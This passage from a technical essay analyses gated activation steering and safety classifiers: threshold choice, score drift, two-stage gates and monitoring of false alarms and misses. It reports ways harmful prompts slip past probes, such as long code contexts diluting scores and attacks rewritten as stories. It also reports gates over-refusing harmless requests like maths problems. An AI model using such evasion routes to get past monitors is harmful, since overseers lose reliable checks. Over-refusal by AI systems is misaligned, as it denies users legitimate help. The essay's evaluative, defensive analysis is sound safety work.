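because k and c · h have the same sign. CAST's score is therefore the absolute value of the cosine between h and c, and prompts with cosines of 0.04 and −0.04 get the same score. In practice, Lee and colleagues first apply the tanh function to each entry of the projection. This changes the score when the entries are large, but tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), so h and −h still score the same.

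The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and the search over comparison directions (acting above or below θ) may look like a correction for that. It isn't one, because replacing c with −c leaves the absolute cosine unchanged. The right comparison depends on which class lies further from zero:

| Average cosine of harmless prompts | Average cosine of harmful prompts | Rule that works |
|---|---|---|
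| 0.02 | 0.06 | act above a threshold |
| −0.06 | −0.02 | act below a threshold |
| −0.04 | 0.04 | neither |

The third row has the largest gap, so a signed cosine would separate its classes best. But with equal spreads, their absolute cosines have the same distribution and an AUROC of 0.5, so the search would have to select another layer. When both classes lie on the same side of zero, as in the first two rows, taking the absolute value doesn't reduce the separation.

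### The grid search and its thresholds

The search calculates the similarity of every training prompt at each candidate layer. It then tries combinations of layer, threshold and comparison direction, and keeps the one with the highest F1. The table shows the selected gates and the refusal rates on 450 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts. Each cell gives the rate without steering, with ungated steering and with CAST.

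| Model | Gate acts at | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | layer 8, above 0.031 | 45.8 / 100.0 / 90.7 | 0.0 / 96.4 / 2.2 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | layer 7, above 0.139 | 80.7 / 84.4 / 86.7 | 3.0 / 80.6 / 3.2 |
| Danube 3 | layer 15, above 0.05 | 46.2 / 77.1 / 69.8 | 0.6 / 46.0 / 1.8 |
| Zephyr | layer 2, above 0.558 | 35.8 / 99.3 / 88.2 | 0.2 / 94.8 / 6.8 |
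| OLMo | layer 8, below 0.04 | 53.1 / 93.3 / 86.2 | 5.2 / 89.6 / 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | layer 7, below 0.048 | 19.3 / 98.0 / 83.3 | 1.0 / 91.8 / 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil | layer 8, below 0.065 | 25.8 / 99.1 / 83.3 | 2.4 / 98.6 / 3.0 |

A threshold set for one model generally won't work for another. The squared cosine between a vector and c is the share of the vector's squared length that lies along c. A cosine of 0.05 corresponds to a share of 0.25%, and Zephyr's 0.558 to 31%, though a small share alone doesn't make a gate bad.

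Three of the gates act when the cosine is below their threshold, so they treat a prompt as harmful because it lacks something that ordinary instructions have. Hermes 2 Pro's vectors have 4,096 entries, so the cosine between c and a random direction has a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or 0.016. The threshold of 0.048 is three times that, so about 99.8% of random directions would score below it and trigger a refusal. Real activations are far from random, but this kind of gate may well fire on harmless prompts that don't resemble Alpaca.

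The search also maximised F1 on equally large classes, so the gates will usually fire too readily where harmful prompts are rare.

The test data are also close to the training data. The harmless prompts in both sets all come from Alpaca. The harmful test prompts come from a benchmark called Sorry-Bench. Lee and colleagues describe them as unseen, but they explain in their appendix that the harmful training prompts are machine-written variations of Sorry-Bench prompts, so some test prompts may have near-duplicates in the training set.

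CAST can combine several conditions, such as "refuse if the prompt is about hate speech or legal advice". False alarms add up in such rules, so five conditions with an FPR of 1% each can give a combined FPR of up to 5%. Reversing the comparison between score and threshold makes the model refuse everything except one topic. Lee and colleagues found that this worked better for hate speech than for legal questions, which are more similar in meaning to the other topics they tested.

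### What the refusal rates leave open

On Hermes 2 Pro, CAST raised refusals of harmful prompts from 19.3% to 83.3%, and refusals of harmless ones only from 1.0% to 2.4%. These refusal rates aren't the gate's TPR and FPR, because the model may refuse a prompt that the gate missed or answer one on which the gate fired. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect refusal vector can fail even when the gate is right.

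If the gate fires on a share p of a class, and its decision is unrelated to how a prompt responds to steering, then

refusal rate with CAST = p × (rate with ungated steering) + (1 − p) × (rate without steering)

For Hermes 2 Pro, this gives a TPR of (83.3 − 19.3)/(98.0 − 19.3), or 81%, and an FPR of 1.5%. Without the assumption, the TPR could be anywhere from 64% to 85% if the model always answers the same prompt in the same way. The gate missed at least 14.7% of harmful prompts, because CAST left 16.7% unrefused and failures of the refusal vector explain at most 2.0 points of that. It could have missed the whole 16.7%, plus the 19.3% that the model refuses by itself. By the same reasoning, the FPR could be anywhere from 1.4% to 10.6%.

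A weak refusal vector can hide a gate's false positives, because the model doesn't refuse every prompt that is steered. With CAST, Danube 3 refused fewer harmless prompts than Hermes 2 Pro (1.8% against 2.4%). But ungated steering made Danube 3 refuse only 46% of harmless prompts, so the formula gives it an FPR of 2.6%, higher than Hermes 2 Pro's. For the larger Qwen model, the formula gives an impossible TPR of 159%, because the model refused more harmful prompts with CAST than with ungated steering. Steering probably undid some of the model's own refusals, and the gate happened to leave some of those prompts unsteered.

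The refusal detector adds its own errors. Besides using a trained classifier, it counts any answer as a refusal if it contains a listed word or phrase, such as "harm", "illegal" or "consequences". An answer that complied with a harmful request but added a warning containing one of these words would count as a refusal.

Recording whether the gate fired on each test prompt would give the TPR and FPR directly. This takes less computation than the published test, because the model only has to process the prompts. The refusal rate among harmful prompts on which the gate fired would then measure how well the steering works.

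### Maths problems that trigger a safety gate

Luo, Wei and Zhao (2026), in *Detecting What Queries Seek*, found that a CAST gate can do well on harmless prompts that sound alarming and still fail on ordinary ones. With CAST, Gemma3-4B complied with 95.6% of the alarming but harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 97.2% without steering. But CAST lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 84.7% to 24.7%. In one example, CAST refused a question about how many grams of chips fit into a daily calorie limit.

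The drop in accuracy gives a lower bound on the FPR. The model picked its most probable token at every step, so its answer could change only if the gate fired. The gate must therefore have fired on at least 60% of the 300 maths problems. Accuracy fell by 4.3 points on Qwen3-8B and by only 0.3 on Phi4-mini, so the failure depends heavily on the model.

Luo and colleagues attribute such errors to the residual stream, which mixes information from earlier layers and tokens. Their own gate reads only what one layer's feed-forward network adds to the stream. This is the part of the layer that processes each token separately, and many researchers believe that it stores knowledge. The method averages these outputs over the prompt, subtracts the overall mean and keeps 96 principal components. It then acts if

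cos(x, μ_harmful) − cos(x, μ_harmless) ≥ θ

where x is the prompt's reduced vector and the two μ are the class averages.

The two classes are the same size and centring makes the overall mean zero, so the class means are opposites. The score, which is the difference between x's cosines with the two means, therefore equals 2 cos(x, μ_harmful), or twice the signed cosine with the mean-difference direction. Unlike CAST, the new gate keeps the cosine's sign, centres the activations and uses the labels to find its direction. It also reads a different part of the model.

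| | Jailbreaks resisted (%): CAST / new gate | Average on four harmless benchmarks (%): unsteered / CAST / new gate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi4-mini | 97.6 / 97.8 | 83.3 / 74.8 / 81.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 98.6 / 97.4 | 82.9 / 60.8 / 81.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2 / 98.0 | 89.0 / 85.0 / 87.4 |

The gain is mostly on harmless prompts. An ablation partly supports the explanation, since the new gate did worse when it read the residual stream instead. It also did worse when a plain projection replaced the comparison with class averages, so the form of the score matters too.

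Luo and colleagues also chose their layer, number of components and threshold by F1 on balanced classes, with 505 prompts each from AdvBench and Alpaca. They report that results on Qwen3-8B hardly changed for thresholds from −0.01 to 0.03, and infer a wide margin between the classes. Those thresholds span only 1% of the possible range of −2 to 2, so this is weak evidence for a wide margin unless the scores are tightly bunched.

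### A strength between zero and one

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the switch with a dial. Their method, DSAS, which first appeared in December 2025, trains a logistic regression at each steered layer to tell undesired text from neutral text. Its output g, between 0 and 1, sets the strength for each token:

new activation = (1 − g) × original + g × steered

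If a method adds a vector αv, gating changes the added vector to gαv, where g is the gate's value. DSAS checks every token as the model writes, so unlike CAST, which checks only the prompt, it can respond when an answer turns toxic halfway through.

In the main experiments, the classifiers were trained on just 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences, after PCA reduced the activations to five components. For each method, the table shows the lowest toxicity in the models' answers reached while perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed within 5% of the unsteered model's and accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, stayed within 3%.

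| Toxicity (%) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| Contrastive vector, ungated | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Contrastive vector with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

DSAS improved steering with the contrastive vector on all three models. On Gemma 2, CAST did much worse than ungated steering, so a poor gate can be worse than no gate. However, when DSAS was used with two other steering methods, toxicity on the larger Qwen model was higher (12.8% and 13.8%) than with CAST. The table doesn't show that adjusting steering strength continuously works better than turning it on or off, because CAST and DSAS also differ in their detectors and steering vectors.

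Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that the classifier's confidence is well calibrated on new toxicity data. But the training classes were equally large, so if one context in 1,000 is toxic, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a 0.1% probability of toxicity, and DSAS would still steer at half strength. If the classifier can't separate the classes at all, its output stays near 0.5 everywhere, so DSAS steers all contexts about equally, as ordinary steering does. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues consider this partly an advantage, but an operator who wants harmless answers left alone would see it as a failure. DSAS can skip layers whose classifiers have low accuracy, although the toxicity experiments didn't use this option.

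### Gating single dimensions

CAST and DSAS decide when to steer, and then change every entry of the activation vector. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add two gates that decide which entries to change. One of them uses AUROC. It treats each entry as a score, calculates how well that entry separates undesired from desired text, and keeps the entry only if its AUROC is more than seven standard deviations from 0.5. For an entry without any information, with n₁ and n₂ examples in the two classes, the standard deviation is

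σ₀ = √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂))

With 700 examples per class, σ₀ is 0.0154, so an entry passes if its AUROC is below 0.39 or above 0.61. This tests whether the separation is statistically significant, not how large it is, so with 10,000 examples per class an AUROC of 0.53 would pass. With the 32 per class that DSAS used, no entry could pass, because its AUROC would have to be below 0 or above 1.

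The other gate works during generation. It fits a normal distribution to each entry for each class, and steers an entry only if its current value is more likely under the undesired class than the desired one. An entry with an AUROC of 0.61 has a d′ of about 0.4, so with equal spreads this decision is wrong 42% of the time, and any effect must come from many weak decisions together. The rule also assumes both classes are equally common, which Fereidouni and colleagues list as a limitation. They suggest a lower prior for the undesired class when most contexts are harmless.

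They tested the gates on toxicity with roughly the same limits on perplexity and MMLU as in the DSAS study:

| Toxic continuations (%) | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52 | 6.42 |
| CAST | 3.70 | 3.56 |
| CAST with both new gates | 2.14 | 2.12 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 4.06 |
| DSAS with the AUROC gate only | 2.06 | 3.18 |
| DSAS with the second gate only | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| DSAS with both new gates | 0.48 | 2.32 |

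Most of the improvement comes from the second gate. Adding the AUROC gate to it helped in six of eight settings but made DSAS on Qwen-3 worse. The eight settings also included removing concepts such as "football". A high AUROC shows that an entry can carry the concept, but not whether it does so at the current token.

### Two dials for medical questions

Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, use graded gates to keep a model's answers consistent with the facts in a patient's record. One detector checks the user's newest message for false claims, and the other checks for pressure to agree. Each outputs a number between 0 and 1 that scales its own steering vector at selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. The steering fades after the first few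 tokens of the answer.

On messages held out from training, the false-claim detectors had AUROCs of 0.744 for MedGemma-1.5-4B and 0.807 for Gemma-3-12B. The pressure detectors had AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.841, respectively. The false-claim gates opened on about 4% of normal questions, and the pressure gates on about 2%.

The unsteered MedGemma gave in during 570 of 600 conversations with increasingly forceful false claims, pressure or both. The steered model held out longer in 551 conversations and gave in earlier in 12. Steered Gemma held out longer in 487 and gave in earlier in 48. These results are better than expected from the AUROCs. If the scores of the two classes had equal spreads, an AUROC of 0.744 and an FPR of 4% would correspond to a TPR of only about 20%. The held-out messages were therefore probably harder to tell apart than the normal questions and scripted pressure in the main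 test. Tripathi and colleagues don't compare gated steering with the same steering always on, so their results don't show how much the gate contributes.

A separate test revealed false alarms that tests on normal questions miss. It used 100 conversations in which the model's previous answer was wrong and the user rightly asked it to check the record again. MedGemma's dial for false claims averaged 0.993, nearly full strength, and Gemma's averaged 0.512. The detectors probably respond to contradiction, whether or not the user is right. The consequences were mild. MedGemma rejected information from the record in two cases and Gemma in none. Here the steering pushed towards the record, which the user also wanted. A refusal vector behind the same gate would have blocked most of these requests.

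### Hard and graded gates near the threshold

A hard gate is most fragile for prompts that score close to the threshold. *CAST*, a demonstration notebook by Lee, Padhi and colleagues, gives the similarity scores of eight prompts sent to Hermes 2 Pro with a gate that makes the model refuse legal questions. The gate triggers a refusal when the score is below 0.038. It decides all eight correctly, since the four legal prompts score between 0.030 and 0.035 and the four non-legal prompts between 0.039 and 0.042. But three of the non-legal prompts are within 0.0016 of the threshold. If every score dropped by 0.002, the model would refuse all three, including a request for a short story about a dog. The threshold's F1 on the tuning data was 0.829, which would mean errors on 17% of each class if the classes were balanced and had equal error rates.

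With a graded gate, the same small drop would change the strength only slightly. Suppose each class's scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the AUROC is 0.98, and a logistic gate is calibrated on balanced classes. The gate's strength is 0.43 at a tenth of a standard deviation below the midpoint between the classes, 0.5 at the midpoint, and 0.57 at a tenth above it. Over the same range, a hard gate set at the midpoint jumps from 0 to 1.

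This smoothness has a price, because the graded gate steers harmless prompts more on average and harmful ones less:

| | Hard gate at the midpoint | Graded gate |
|---|---|---|
| Average strength on harmful prompts | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Average strength on harmless prompts | 0.07 | 0.11 |

If the benefit and damage of steering were both proportional to its strength, the hard gate would give more benefit and do less damage. The graded gate can do less damage if damage grows faster than strength. For example, if damage grows with the square of the strength, the average damage to harmless prompts is 0.054 with the graded gate and 0.074 with the hard one. Damage plausibly does grow faster than strength, since Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues saw fluency and accuracy fall sharply only at high strengths.

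The effect of a graded gate also depends on whether the behaviour comes in degrees, as toxicity does, or is all-or-nothing, as refusal is. If the model starts refusing a prompt at half steering strength, the graded gate above has the same effect on that prompt as a switch at the midpoint, so a small change in the score can still determine whether the user gets an answer.

In the most direct comparison so far, Fereidouni and colleagues tested CAST's on/off gate and DSAS's graded gate with the same steering vector at the same layer. The graded gate left slightly less toxicity on Gemma-3 (3.52% against 3.70%) but more on Qwen-3 (4.06% against 3.56%), so neither had a clear advantage. But the two methods used different detectors, so a cleaner experiment would feed the same score into both gates.

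A graded gate has no single FPR, so an operator can instead report the distribution of steering strengths in each class, or the share of harmless prompts whose steering strength exceeds a small threshold. In the example above, 24% of harmless prompts would get more than a tenth of the full strength.

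## What happens to a threshold on real traffic?

An operator sets a threshold on one collection of prompts and then applies it to others. If all the new scores are higher or lower by the same amount, their order doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same. But both error rates change because the threshold is fixed.

In the example with normal scores, a standard deviation of 1 in each class and an AUROC of 0.98, the harmless prompts have a mean score of 0 and the harmful ones have a mean of 2.90. A threshold of 2.33 gives an FPR of 1%. If every score rises by half a standard deviation, the effect is the same as lowering the threshold to 1.83. The FPR then rises to 3.4%, the share of a standard normal distribution that lies above 1.83.

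| Shift of all scores, in standard deviations | AUROC | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 0.34 |
| −0.5 | 0.98 | 0.24% | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.98 | 1.0% | 0.72 |
| +0.5 | 0.98 | 3.4% | 0.86 |
| +1 | 0.98 | 9.2% | 0.94 |

Operators tend to notice an upward shift because users complain about refusals. A downward shift reduces complaints, so it can go unnoticed for months while the gate misses almost half of harmful prompts. A shift also changes the FPR by a larger factor when the gate is strict. With a threshold set for an FPR of 0.05%, the same upward shift of half a standard deviation raises the FPR to 0.26%, about five times the target.

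Often only part of the traffic shifts. Suppose a tenth of the prompts in each class are in a language where scores are one standard deviation higher. The overall FPR rises to 1.8%, but users of that language face an FPR of 9.2% and get about half of all false alarms. The AUROC over all prompts falls only from 0.98 to 0.975.

### Common causes of a shift

- Longer contexts change the pooled score, in a direction that depends on the pooling rule.
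- Other languages may have a different average score if researchers fitted the direction mainly on English prompts.
- New harmless topics, for example after a product gains many users in chemistry, can add prompts with high scores to the negative class.
- A new system prompt, the operator's standing instructions that the model reads before the user's text, can move every score at once, because the activations at each token draw on all earlier tokens.
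- An updated model produces different activations for the same prompt, so its average score can differ even if the old direction still separates the classes.

A new threshold can correct for a shift in the scores, but not for a change in the direction used to compute them. After instruction tuning rotated Gemma-3's harm direction, the old direction caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts even with the threshold set correctly for 1% FPR, so an operator would have had to refit the direction. An operator can tell the two problems apart by keeping a set of labelled prompts and rescoring it after every change. If the scores have moved but the AUROC hasn't, a new threshold is usually enough.

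### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues encountered this problem with probes that use activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on about 3,200 prompts, nearly all short. For each probe, they chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error on validation data, which contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks. Their test error also includes false alarms on harmless security questions, each weighted a twenty-fifth as much as a false alarm on an ordinary prompt.

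The main training data contained no long prompts, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the memory of the training chips. Including them in one experiment made training cost 22 times as much. For the tests, the team added whole code repositories to ordinary coding requests and to attacks. The harmless prompts built this way averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Classifier | FPR, short ordinary prompts | FPR, short security questions | FPR, long ordinary prompts | FNR, short attacks | FNR, long attacks |
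|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Probe with maximum pooling (20 heads) | 1.1% | 6.0% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

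The mean-pooling probe misses nearly every long attack because the code dilutes the harmful tokens' scores. If 50 of 900,000 tokens are harmful, they move the average score by about 0.006% of the difference between their average score and that of the other tokens.

Maximum pooling has the opposite problem, because the highest score tends to rise with the number of tokens. If the scores of harmless tokens were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the highest of 100 would typically be about 2.5 and the highest of a million about 4.9. A threshold of 4 would work well on short prompts but flag practically every long one. Raising it to 5.5 for long prompts would bring the FPR back down, but the gate would then miss a harmful passage with a score of 4.5 that it would catch in a short prompt. Length also changes how prompts rank, since a harmless prompt of a million tokens would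 typically score higher than a short prompt containing that passage.

The selected probe combines the two rules by taking a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and using the highest average as the score. A single odd token has less influence on this score, while a harmful passage of ten tokens or more keeps its full score. Although its training data contained no long prompts, this probe handled them almost as well as the probe trained on them.

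The figures for long attacks are less precise than they look. The paper gives the size of this test set as both 1,718 and 436, but most of the reported rates are multiples of 1/231. If the set had 231 prompts, the selected probe missed seven, and the 95% Wilson interval for its FNR is 1.5% to 6.1%.

A combined error figure can also hide a very high error rate on one kind of prompt. The attention probe that missed 88% of long attacks has a weighted test error of 3.5%, compared with 2.6% for the selected probe. Low error rates on ordinary prompts don't guarantee low error rates on prompts written to evade the score. The selected probe's FNR rose from 8.6% on short attacks to 42.5% on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

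Kramár and colleagues also paired the selected probe with a prompted classifier, a language model that classifies only the prompts on which the probe is uncertain. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier, the pair outperformed Flash alone while using about a fiftieth of the compute. Pairing the probe with Flash also worked better than pairing it with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of compute. The advantage over Flash alone may be slightly inflated, because the team used the test results to pick the best operating point. They argue that this matters little when only one number varies.

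Google has since used the team's findings to deploy such probes in its Gemini products. However, the error rates above come from test sets, not live traffic.

### Published flag rates

A developer can measure a gate's flag rate, the share of all traffic on which it acts, without labelling a single prompt. With a base rate of π,

flag rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

The FPR therefore can't be much higher than the flag rate when harmful prompts are rare, but it can be much lower if most of the flagged prompts are harmful.

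*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first classifier system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, but that figure comes from only 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Cunningham and colleagues' newest system has a refusal rate of 0.05%, though much of the drop probably comes from the choice of threshold. When they rebuilt the earlier design and set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The new system's clearer gains are that it needs much less computation and resists attacks better. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, just over a quarter of the earlier design's rate.

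A threshold can refuse a different share of real traffic than of the calibration data. In the same study, a single classifier that reads each question together with the answer was also set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but it refused 0.038% of production traffic. If the scores are normally distributed, this means production scores were about 0.3 standard deviations lower. Users got fewer refusals than planned, but the operator could have lowered the threshold and caught more attacks within the original limit.

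When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This can't be compared directly with a rate of 0.05% of requests, because a session can contain many requests. If a gate flags 0.5% of requests independently, 4.9% of ten-request sessions will contain at least one flag. The reported figure also isn't a false positive rate, because Anthropic had chosen to reroute most requests about biology and chemistry, whether or not they were harmless.

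An average over all sessions is also a poor guide to what a particular user will see. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, shows that Fable 5's fallback rates differ widely between benchmarks and reach 100% on ProgramBench. A reporter asked the model "What is protein?" and got an answer from a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. The same question got a normal response soon afterwards.

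### Where flagged prompts go

When Fable 5 launched, Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests and users got a notice. Anthropic says it started with a very broad biology classifier and refined it later to avoid delaying the model's release. Refinement doesn't always reduce flags, though. After suspending access to Fable 5, Anthropic restored it with a new cybersecurity classifier that, by its own account, flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

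*Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the two-stage gate that Claude Opus 5 uses for cybersecurity. A probe checks the model's activations on every request. A second model reviews what the probe flags, and if the second model also flags the request, it falls back to Opus 4.8. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document the model opens can trigger a fallback even when the user's question is harmless. Fallbacks are less common than on Fable 5, though.

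According to the product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, teams whose legitimate work in cybersecurity or the life sciences triggers the safeguards can apply for adjusted ones. These teams probably write many of the highest-scoring harmless prompts. Handling their prompts separately should shorten the upper tail of the negative class, so the gate for everyone else could use a lower threshold at the same FPR.

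Other developers also use two stages. Cunningham and colleagues mention that OpenAI first runs a fast classifier that checks only whether a text concerns a high-risk topic such as biology, but they give no rates for it.

### The arithmetic of a two-stage gate

Suppose a cheap score has a TPR of 0.98 and an FPR of 0.05, and a costly check has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.02 on the prompts that the cheap score flags. The gate acts only if both do, so the rates multiply:

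TPR = 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931

FPR = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001

If 100 of 100,000 prompts are harmful, the first-stage score flags 98 harmful prompts and 4,995 harmless ones. The second-stage check therefore runs on only 5.1% of traffic. It flags 93 of the harmful prompts and about 100 of the harmless ones, so nearly half of the final triggers are correct. The first-stage score alone would have a precision of 2%.

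The compute saved by a two-stage system depends mostly on how much the first stage uses, because it runs on all traffic. In an earlier version of Cunningham and colleagues' system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on all traffic, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that total. The final version replaced the first classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic. This lowers the total from 0.43 to about 0.055, which fits the eightfold reduction they report.

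The multiplication is valid only if the second pair of rates was measured on prompts that the first stage flagged. Operators often have the second check's rates on all prompts instead, and multiplying those assumes that the two checks make independent errors within each class. The errors usually aren't independent. For example, both checks may well flag a harmless question about malware.

Let a and b be the shares of a class on which the two checks act, and ρ the correlation between their yes-or-no decisions within that class. The share on which both act is

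ab + ρ√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

In this example, the square root happens to be 0.0305 for both classes.

| Correlation within each class | TPR | FPR | False alarms per 100,000 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.931 | 0.10% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.934 | 0.41% | 410 |
| 0.3 | 0.940 | 1.02% | 1,020 |
| 0.62 (the maximum) | 0.950 | 2.00% | 2,000 |

Correlated errors raise the TPR slightly, because the two checks tend to miss the same prompts instead of different ones. But they also make the FPR ten times as high at a correlation of 0.3 as it is with independent errors. At the maximum correlation, the first stage removes none of the second stage's false alarms and only saves computing.

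This is a reason to combine checks that work differently. Cunningham and colleagues found a lower rank correlation between a probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers, but they measured it on attack attempts, and the combined FPR depends on the correlation among harmless prompts. For escalated traffic, their system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's and compares the sum with a threshold. An operator can avoid most of these calculations by running the complete gate on a sample of ordinary traffic and counting how often it acts.

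### Monitoring false positives

Because ordinary traffic is nearly all harmless, an operator can track the FPR without labels, for example by recomputing the 99th percentile of recent scores and comparing it with the threshold. If the percentile has risen from 2.33 to 2.83, the scores of harmless prompts have probably risen by half a standard deviation. Doing this separately for each language, length band and product would reveal shifts that don't show up in the overall percentile.

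The flag rate is an even simpler signal. A gate that refuses 0.05% of 100,000 prompts a day refuses about 50, with random variation of about 7 from day to day, so a doubling would be obvious within a day. The count doesn't show whether the extra flags are attacks or false alarms, so somebody has to read a sample of them, which requires stored conversations. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, for 30 days, and names finding false positives as one reason.

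New gates can go through the same checks before they affect anyone. Cunningham and colleagues got their 0.05% figure from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored production traffic and recorded what it would have refused.

Updating the threshold automatically is riskier than monitoring it. Suppose a script keeps the flag rate at 1%, and during an attack the share of harmful prompts rises to 5%. Harmful prompts fill the top of the score distribution, so the script raises the threshold from 2.33 to about 3.75, and the TPR falls from 0.72 to 0.20 during the attack. When the target rate is very low, even the harmful prompts in normal traffic distort the percentile. With one harmful prompt in 1,000, a threshold that flags 0.05% of all traffic has an FPR of only 0.02% and a TPR of 0.27, compared with 0.35 at an FPR of 0.05%. It is safer to recalibrate on a sample from which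 reviewers have removed the harmful prompts, and to have a person approve any large change.

### Monitoring misses

The FNR is harder to monitor because measuring it requires prompts known to be harmful, and the flagged prompts include none of the harmful ones the gate missed. In the example with 100 harmful prompts among 100,000 and a threshold of 2.33, the gate misses 28, or about one in every 3,500 of the almost 99,000 unflagged prompts. A reviewer reading random unflagged prompts would have to read more than 100,000, on average, to find 30 misses.

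Sampling prompts just below the threshold finds misses more efficiently. About 80% of the misses score within one standard deviation of the threshold, and roughly one prompt in 370 in that range is harmful. But this method finds only misses that score near the threshold, and a new kind of attack may score no higher than a harmless request for a recipe.

Another method is to send a fixed set of known attacks through the live system every day. This detects a shift after a new model version or system prompt, and nobody has to read user conversations. However, the set becomes outdated as attacks change, so a stable TPR on it is weak evidence of the TPR on newer attacks.

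A classifier that uses more compute can also label a random sample of traffic. The 78% catch rate of Claude's self-assessment was measured this way. According to Business Today, the self-assessment has run on a large share of Claude's traffic since June 2026 and doesn't block anything, so it can also provide a second check on conversations that the blocking gate let through.

Monitoring also has to confirm that the gate is running. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters for biological weapons had been off for 11 months on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the logging, so no record of flagged exchanges existed. Counting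 flags separately for each platform would probably have exposed the fault early, because a working filter is unlikely to flag nothing in millions of exchanges. A daily test with known attacks would probably have exposed it early too.

Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 go through the stored exchanges, and that it flagged 1,197. Of these, 757 came from the company's staff, 378 came from deliberate tests of the safeguards, and 62 came from neither. People read the 62 and a sample of 30 of the tests. They found no clearly worrying misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose. They read only exchanges that Sonnet 5 had flagged, so how much misuse the review could have missed depends on that model's FNR.
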